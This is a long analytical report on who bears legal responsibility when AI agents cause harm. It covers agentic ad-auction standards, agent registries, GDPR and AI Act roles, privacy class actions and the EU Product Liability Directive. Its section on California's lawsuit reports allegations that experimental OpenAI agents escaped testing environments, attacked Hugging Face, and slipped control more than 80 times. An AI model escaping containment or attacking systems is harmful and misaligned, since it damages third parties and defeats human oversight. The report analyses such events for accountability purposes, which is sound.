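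None of this gives Dara anywhere to complain. She has no contract with Fetchwell, Medley or Codebook and may not know that an agent bought the gloves. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026), an independent researcher's draft for a possible internet standard, identifies this omission. A signed permission can show what someone allowed, and a receipt can show that an agent used the permission, but neither necessarily shows where an affected person can contest the action or whether a complaint will stop it. In Bovens's terms, the records would help a forum, but Dara still has to find one, and her employer is the obvious place to start.

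### Agents inside the ad auction

The advertising industry is now adding agents to the system that exposed Ana's data. IAB Tech Lab's Agentic Real Time Framework (ARTF), final since August 2026, lets one company run its software inside another company's auction. Suppose a data broker gives Midmarket a sealed software package, called a container, which Midmarket runs on its own servers. When Ana opens a page, Midmarket sends the container selected parts of the bid request. The container returns a proposed change, such as adding the label "auto intenders", along with the purpose of the change. Midmarket then accepts or rejects it. According to *Is the future agentic?* (Hann, 2026), ARTF permits seven purposes, including adjusting a deal's minimum price and lowering a bid.

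The framework calls the host, here Midmarket, the "orchestrator". In IAB Tech Lab's separate scheme for buying agents, as PPC Land describes it, "orchestration" is the top layer of agents, which divides up an advertiser's budget. A law that used "orchestrator" without defining it could therefore apply to either the host or the company running that top layer.

ARTF could protect Ana better than a promise in a contract. By default, a container can communicate only with its host, so the broker's software can process her data but cannot send it back to the broker. If Pinebid had to bid from inside Midmarket's systems in this way, it could not store old bid requests. This is already technically possible. PPC Land reports that in April 2026 Bedrock Platform, a DSP, ran its entire bidder inside Index Exchange's systems. But a host and its partner can agree to exceptions to the network ban, and the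 framework does not stop Midmarket from broadcasting ordinary bid requests to everyone else.

Sealing the software also makes mistakes harder to explain. PPC Land notes that, by design, neither company inspects what happens inside the container, and that Midmarket need not tell the broker whether it used a proposed change. If the label on Ana is wrong, the broker may have no record of what its code did in her case, and Midmarket can see the result but cannot read the code. Midmarket still decides which data go in and which changes come out. IAB UK calls hosts "gatekeepers" for both, which would make it hard for Midmarket to argue that it was only following instructions.

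Other agents work before the auction, planning campaigns and negotiating deals. IAB Tech Lab groups its standards for them with ARTF under the name Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* (Rijo, 2026) describes IAB Tech Lab's buying agent, which divides a budget, compares sellers, negotiates prices, gets a person's approval, books the deals and produces an audit trail. IAB Tech Lab (2026) announced version 3.0 in September to standardise the steps from an advertiser's request for proposals to the purchase. The proposed form has 71 fields under 11 headings, with only three requiring negotiation, according to *IAB Tech Lab gives industry until October 22 to weigh in* (Rijo, 2026). Such a form should be easier to audit than a free conversation between two language models, because software can compare what each side entered.

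A rival standard, the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), appeared in October 2025. *Industry Coalition Ushers in Age of Agent-to-Agent Trading with Ad Context Protocol* (Cross-Kovoor, 2025) describes it as a common way for agents to communicate with ad platforms and with one another. Its six founders included Yahoo and PubMatic. IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, Anthony Katsur, objected that the industry did not need "another industry trade group", according to The Current's *IAB Tech Lab, not a fan of AdCP* (2025). In August 2026 a colleague of his listed 13 functions that both standards cover, and rejected the popular idea that one standard handles planning and the other handles the auction.

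Competition may improve both standards, but it complicates enforcement. AdCP has its own registry, run by AgenticAdvertising.org, whose interim board includes a former head of the IAB, according to Digiday. If IAB Tech Lab removed a dishonest agent from its list, the agent could keep trading under the other standard.

### What a registry entry proves

IAB Tech Lab opened its Agent Registry in March 2026. MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab's Katsur 'Clears The Air' On Agentic Mission* calls it the "trust layer" of the trade. To register, a company must supply the agent's name, a web domain and the address where the agent can be reached. PPC Land (2026) describes three checks. The company adds a code to its domain's records to show it controls the domain, and the registry tests whether the address works and checks the company against its privacy ID, the number it holds under the TCF or a related system.

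On 11 March the registry had ten active entries, and only PubMatic's showed a privacy ID. PPC Land says the registry approves an entry only if the company's domain, legal identity and privacy ID match. That seems inconsistent with the nine active entries that had no ID, and the registration form made the ID optional. At that point, an entry proved roughly that whoever controlled a domain had registered a working address. It did not prove that the agent handled data lawfully, bid honestly or worked as described. The registry may have become stricter as it grew, but checking those three details would still not test how an agent behaves.

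Knowing who runs an agent helps a regulator, which needs a name and address before it can ask questions. It would not have helped Rowan House, though, because Medley was a real wholesaler and Codebook was a real database with an old entry in it.

ExchangeWire's *Agentic Advertising Needs Interoperability, Standardisation, and Adoption to Thrive* (2026) argues that the registry will bring agents the same transparency that ads.txt and sellers.json brought to websites and sellers. However, misinformation sites passed ads.txt and sellers.json checks by sharing accounts. Ads.txt is also more like adagents.json, a file in the rival AdCP standard, than like IAB Tech Lab's registry. According to Agile Brand Guide, adagents.json names the agents that a publisher has authorised, whereas an entry in the registry does not show that Harbour News has authorised anyone.

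### A permission that travels

An agent's permission is like Ana's TC String, which Larkbid could read but not verify. A signature would show whether another company had altered the permission, but not whether the customer had given it. If Fetchwell's sign-up page had "use new suppliers" switched on by default, Rowan House's mandate would record a choice the manager never made, even though its signature was valid.

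Someone has to be able to compare the permission with what happened, and want to. This is easy with payments. The payment company can refuse an order above €150, and Rowan House will see €130 leave its account and can dispute it. Personal data is hard to check, as it was in the auctions. If the agent told Codebook about Dara's allergy, no monthly statement would list the disclosure. A mandate could forbid sharing staff health data, but Codebook could not tell that the agent had broken it, and Dara would have no way of knowing that it existed.

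Rowan House can stop later payments by telling the payment company to reject a mandate. Withdrawing permission to use data remains difficult, because Rowan House would have to reach every agent that had received the data, including those that Medley's agent recruited. Hann says that the new advertising standards extend the TCF. If so, agents in the auctions will start with consent strings that some sites still fill in wrongly.

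### Do existing legal roles cover the orchestrator?

The EU's AI Act has no role called orchestrator, but its existing roles may be enough. Fetchwell supplies the agent under its own name, so it is the system provider, and Rowan House is the deployer. Medley's agent is a separate system with its own provider and deployer. These roles are clear enough, but they bring few duties here because buying gloves is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

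The fit is worse for a high-risk agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, but Fetchwell's agent acquired Codebook in the middle of a task. Suppose Claimwright sold Eastmoor an agent that decides housing applications and looks for its own sources of information about applicants. From December 2027, Claimwright would need written agreements with the suppliers of its tools, apart from most open-source ones. It could not have negotiated one with the supplier of a database its agent found ten seconds earlier. The agent could accept the database's standard terms, but those would be unlikely to promise the help Claimwright needs to meet its obligations as provider. The safest reading for Claimwright is that a high-risk agent should use only tools from a list agreed in advance. That would remove some of the benefit of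 having an agent, but it seems justified when the agent is deciding whether someone gets a home.

Data protection law already covers the orchestrator's main decision, which is whom to involve. If Fetchwell handles Dara's data for Rowan House, it is probably a processor and needs authorisation before it brings in another processor. Rowan House can give general authorisation, but Fetchwell must then tell it about each addition so that it has a chance to object. If an agent recruits Codebook and sends it data within a second, Rowan House has no time to object.

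Jenkins and colleagues write that the law attaches duties to roles that "do not map cleanly" onto an agent's work from start to finish. Yet they think the main difficulty is making existing duties work across the chain, and they see no need to invent accountability from scratch. The glove order supports their view. Deciding which company is the orchestrator takes some argument, but it leads to Fetchwell, which already has a legal role. Outside high-risk uses and personal data, however, the law mostly does not require Fetchwell to vet the partners its agent finds or to record why the agent chose them.

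### And the authors of the protocols?

Protocol authors are further from the harm. Lotfi and colleagues say that A2A leaves identity and trust to the companies that use it, and mostly recommends security measures rather than requiring them. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the July version of MCP moves important security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The A2A and MCP authors are more like IAB Tech Lab, which wrote OpenRTB and left legal compliance to its users, than IAB Europe, which could expel companies from the TCF and became a joint controller of the strings.

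There is a case for expecting more of the people who write agent protocols. When a protocol makes the customer's identity optional, thousands of agents are likely to leave it out. No single company can fix that, because only the protocol's writers can change the rule for everyone. They also know about the risk, since researchers have published it, so they could not plead ignorance under Thompson's test.

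However, the protocol's authors did not see the glove order, choose Codebook or earn anything from the sale. Companies that need stronger checks can add them using existing standards. As with consent rules, making authors responsible for every use might also discourage them from publishing protocols. If the organisations behind a protocol also sell agents or models that use it, the law can already apply to them as providers.

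The operator of a registry is closer to IAB Europe's position. Suppose IAB Tech Lab required every registered agent to carry a TC String in a set form, inspected the agents' records and removed any agent that failed. Ana would be better protected, but IAB Tech Lab would be influencing how companies handle her choices, and a court could find it a joint controller of the TC String. The operator of a registry that checks only web addresses would probably avoid that responsibility.

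## Who pays when the fault cannot be traced to one company?

Suppose the latex gloves had given Dara a severe reaction instead of a rash. She spends a week in hospital, cannot work for most of a year and loses €90,000 in all. A court finds three companies liable and assigns half the fault to Codebook for its outdated entry, a third to Fetchwell for letting its agent rely on an unvetted source, and a sixth to Medley for incomplete product data. Codebook, which gave its database away, is insolvent and pays nothing.

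### One loss under different rules

Under several liability, each company pays only its own share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, Dara can collect the whole €90,000 from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover the others' shares. The table assumes that she collects from Fetchwell.

| Rule | Dara bears | Fetchwell pays | Medley pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €45,000 | €30,000 | €15,000 |
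| Joint and several; Fetchwell can recover only Medley's own share | €0 | €75,000 | €15,000 |
| Joint and several; the solvent companies split Codebook's share in proportion to their own | €0 | €60,000 | €30,000 |

Some places mix the rules. California generally applies joint and several liability to financial losses and several liability to pain and suffering. If €30,000 of Dara's loss were for pain and suffering, she could not recover Codebook's half of that and would receive €75,000 in total.

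Joint and several liability also leaves the companies, rather than the injured person, to work out their percentages of the fault. Dara could sue only Fetchwell and leave it to argue with Medley about their shares afterwards. The two companies have the logs and contracts that she lacks.

Ana still has to show that the company she sues is liable. That is a problem if only one of several companies did the damage and nobody knows which. For example, Larkbid, Oakbid and Pinebid all held her data, and one of them passed it to a broker. Market-share liability is one of the older legal models that Jotwell describes as useful for AI. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not identify the manufacturer decades later, so the court let them claim from each maker in proportion to its share of sales. This was reasonably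 fair because the makers sold essentially the same drug. DSPs, however, handle data differently from one another. If each paid according to the number of bid requests it received, a company that deleted them at once could owe more than one that sold them.

### When one company owes Ana everything

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or other harm caused by an infringement. Under Article 82(4), if several controllers or processors are involved in "the same processing" and are responsible for the harm, each is liable for all of it. One that pays the full amount can recover the others' shares from them. A company is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A processor is liable only if it breached the GDPR's duties for processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions.

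The words "the same processing" matter because the courts divide the auction into separate operations. Suppose Ana loses a job because she is on the broker's list of people with depression. If Harbour News and Slotline jointly sent her data without valid consent, each could owe her full compensation for the harm that transfer caused. But Pinebid's sale to the broker was a different operation. Ana could argue that the unlawful transfer made the sale possible and so helped cause her loss. Harbour News would reply that it had no part in the sale. Article 82(4) does not settle how far a company's liability extends along the chain.

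Ana would also need evidence of harm. In 2023 the CJEU held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

### The Dutch action against Oracle and Salesforce

In August 2020, The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, sued Oracle and Salesforce, seeking compensation under Article 82 for about ten million people. The suit concerns the companies' data management platforms, software that sorts internet users into profiles. The foundation alleges that the companies collected data through cookies, added data from other sources and shared the profiles in real-time bidding.

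According to the Amsterdam district court's judgment, *Vonnis van 29 december 2021* (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2021), the foundation claimed €5 billion for the people affected by Oracle and the same amount for those affected by Salesforce, or alternatively €500 per person. It mainly asked the court to hold the Oracle and Salesforce companies jointly liable to everyone in both groups. Salesforce could then have to compensate someone whose laptop held only Oracle's cookie, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "the same processing" in Article 82. Under the fallback claim, each corporate group would be liable only for its own cookie, which fits Article 82 better.

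Oracle and Salesforce both pointed to others in the chain. Oracle said that websites alone decide which cookies to use. It also said that it has "no direct role" in real-time bidding, according to ITPro's *Oracle hits back at "meritless" GDPR lawsuit*. Salesforce said that it only supplies software and cannot see the personal data its customers process with it.

No court has tested these defences, because the parties are still arguing about whether the foundation may bring the case. A Dutch collective judgment binds everyone in the group who does not opt out, so the organisation must first show that it represents them. The foundation had collected more than 75,000 clicks on a support button on its website, but the district court rejected them as evidence because the text beside the button named neither Oracle nor Salesforce and did not say who the victims were. The foundation had recorded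 IP addresses but did not require names, arguing that collecting more data than it needed would itself break the GDPR.

An appeal court let the case proceed in June 2024, ruling that support from a "not insignificant number" of people was enough. The Dutch Supreme Court set that ruling aside on 17 July 2026. According to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026), the foundation needs support from a sufficiently large part of the whole group. Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court set no percentage. Even if each of the 75,000 clicks came from a different victim, they would represent only 0.75 percent of ten million people. However, support from other organisations also counts.

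The case has gone to the Court of Appeal in The Hague, which will assess the foundation's support as it stands when the court rules. La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) notes that this gives claimants a chance to fix such weaknesses during an appeal. The court must also decide whether people's financial losses are similar enough to handle together. If the foundation succeeds, the case returns to Amsterdam, where the judges must consider whether the GDPR allows an organisation to claim damages for people who never asked it to. The answer depends on a case about Amazon before the CJEU. More than six years after the foundation sued, no court has decided whether Oracle or Salesforce broke the law.

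Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) reports that a Berlin appeal court dismissed a collective claim against X because the users' non-financial harm varied too much from person to person. The claimants can still appeal. The difficulty is real, since a profile that embarrasses one person may lose another a job and never affect a third. But few people will sue if each has to do so alone for €500.

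### The American settlement over Google's auctions

In March 2021, American Google users sued only Google, the company they had a contract with. According to Pritzker Levine's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion to Certify a Settlement Class* (2025), their central complaint was that Google shared personal information with hundreds of auction participants, which they said broke its contract and invaded their privacy. This claim was simpler because it did not require them to find out what any bidder had done with the data.

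The plaintiffs still failed to obtain damages for the group. They had sought more than $1 billion, but in April 2024 the judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action. The judge left open the possibility of a class that sought only court orders. The two sides settled in September 2025, and the judge gave final approval on 26 March 2026.

According to PPC Land (2026), the settlement required Google to offer account holders a setting that removes their user numbers, device identifiers, IP addresses and cookie-matching data from bid requests. Bidders still receive information about the page but would find it much harder to tell who is reading it. The setting went live on 24 April (Hughes, *Google Privacy Settlement Gives Users New Data Control*, 2026), and Google must keep it for three years (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod*, 2026).

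The setting is off until a user turns it on. The plaintiffs' expert assumed that 8.8 percent of the class, or about 15 million of at least 169 million people, would turn it on. That would leave some 154 million as exposed as before. The judge offered to base the lawyers' fees on the number of people who used the setting, but the lawyers preferred immediate payment and received $21.9 million of the $128 million they had asked for. The judge called the settlement "adequate, but by no means excellent" (MediaPost, *Google RTB Settlement Gains Final Approval*).

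The seven people who brought the case received $15,000 each. The other class members received no money but kept the right to claim damages, so Google may still face those claims. Some American privacy suits do lead to payments. Oracle agreed to pay $115 million in a separate class action, and Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed settlement approval* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that settlement in February.

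### AI software as a defective product

Dara would have a stronger claim than Ana under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including through a software update, counts as new.

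The revised Directive expressly covers software, including AI that runs in the cloud. Liability is strict, so a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a court must consider foreseeable uses and a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

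Fetchwell is the manufacturer of the purchasing agent. The manager asked for latex-free gloves and the agent ordered latex ones, so Dara has a good argument that the agent was defective. Quillon's model is a component of the agent, so Quillon is liable too if a defect in the model made the agent defective, and each company can be liable for the whole loss. Quillon is not liable if the defect came from Fetchwell's design or its instructions to Quillon. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates also stays responsible for defects those updates introduce.

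Codebook is a harder case. A digital service can be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer authorised the connection. Fetchwell allowed its agent to find its own tools, which a court might treat as authorisation. But information is not a product under the Directive. In 2021, the CJEU held under the old rules that a newspaper containing dangerous health advice was not a defective product, and a wrong entry in a database looks much the same. Medley would probably not be liable either, because the box correctly stated that the gloves contained latex. Dara might therefore have fewer companies to claim from than in the €90,000 example, but Fetchwell would still owe her the full amount.

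Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for any defects the software introduces.

### Getting the evidence

Dara must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order Fetchwell to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log showing that its agent consulted Codebook. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets.

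In some situations the court presumes part of her case unless Fetchwell disproves it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| Fetchwell fails to disclose the relevant evidence it holds | The agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective |
| The agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The agent was defective |
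| The agent was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but Dara shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these suits AI best. Even Quillon's engineers may be unable to explain why its model relied on Codebook, and Dara would not lose her case for lack of that explanation.

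The disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company has. If Fetchwell never kept a log, it has no log to hand over, and Dara would have to rely on another presumption. A court could take the missing log into account when deciding whether proof was too difficult for her. Otherwise, Fetchwell could benefit from keeping poor records.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work. Nor does it cover Marta's refused insurance claim, which is a purely financial loss. The preamble adds that a privacy breach or discrimination should not be enough by itself to justify compensation. This excludes most of what happened to Ana and would probably exclude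 a housing applicant whom Eastmoor's tool unfairly rejected.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have helped with some of these losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect agreement. Marta can still rely on her insurance contract, but the housing applicant, who has no contract, would depend on discrimination law, the GDPR and national rules on negligence.

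### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in California may show how far a model provider is responsible for harm that happens before it sells a product. On 16 November 2026 the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of this days later from Hugging Face.

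The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without their usual safeguards or proper oversight, in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about these precautions, missed earlier signs of escape and withheld information from investigators. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

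OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pointing to other labs is a weak excuse under Thompson's test, because a shared problem suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen the failure. OpenAI's later improvements bear more on what the court should order than on whether the company was at fault in July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

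The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights a community shares. The state wants orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users, but the orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

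This case tests upstream responsibility more directly than Dara's, because no system provider or deployer stood between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. For the same reason, it may not settle how a developer should share a loss with companies that build on its model. Penalties would go to the state, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its costs.

Four nonprofits filed a broader case under the same law a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and seeks court orders instead of damages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI in June, mainly over alleged harm to ChatGPT users.

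### Should the solvent companies pay?

Joint and several liability lets Dara collect her money without tracing the chain. It also gives Fetchwell a reason to trace it, because Fetchwell can recover Medley's share only with evidence of what Medley did. And it encourages Fetchwell to check whom its agent deals with, which matters because a company with no assets, such as Codebook, has little to fear from a damages claim, so another company needs a reason to guard against its mistakes.

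The drawback is that a company can pay for far more than its own fault. Fetchwell was a third to blame and could end up paying five-sixths of the loss. That seems acceptable, because Fetchwell chose to let its agent use unvetted sources, while Dara had no say. Making Medley pay an extra €15,000 is harder to justify, because Medley never dealt with Codebook. A fairer rule would charge Codebook's share to whichever solvent company brought it into the chain. In longer chains, the companies might argue for years about which one that was, so Dara should be paid first.

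Reed and colleagues objected to burdening one party with matters outside its knowledge and control. Joint and several liability partly answers this objection, because the company that pays first can recover some of the cost from the other liable companies. In practice, a supplier with strong bargaining power may use its contracts to prevent that. The Directive stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but it leaves them fairly free to divide the cost among themselves. Quillon could require every customer to reimburse it for claims, and Fetchwell would have little choice but to accept.

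Small suppliers have the most to lose. Liability for one injury could bankrupt a company with three employees, and a larger customer might refuse to buy from a firm that could never pay its share. The Directive offers some protection by letting a manufacturer agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small company that supplied defective software. Dara's compensation would stay the same, and Fetchwell would absorb the cost. But Fetchwell must agree to this, and it may prefer to buy from a larger supplier. Jotwell similarly warns that rules aimed at dominant companies can end up protecting them from new competitors.

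Insurance could spread the cost if insurers can estimate the risk. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would discourage its use unless companies had better ways to manage and insure the risk. They are promoting their own registry for this purpose, but the concern is reasonable. An insurer that cannot find out which tools an agent uses will charge a high premium or refuse cover. Fetchwell could get better terms by restricting its agent to a fixed list of suppliers and keeping logs. If no company in the chain can pay, the Directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money.
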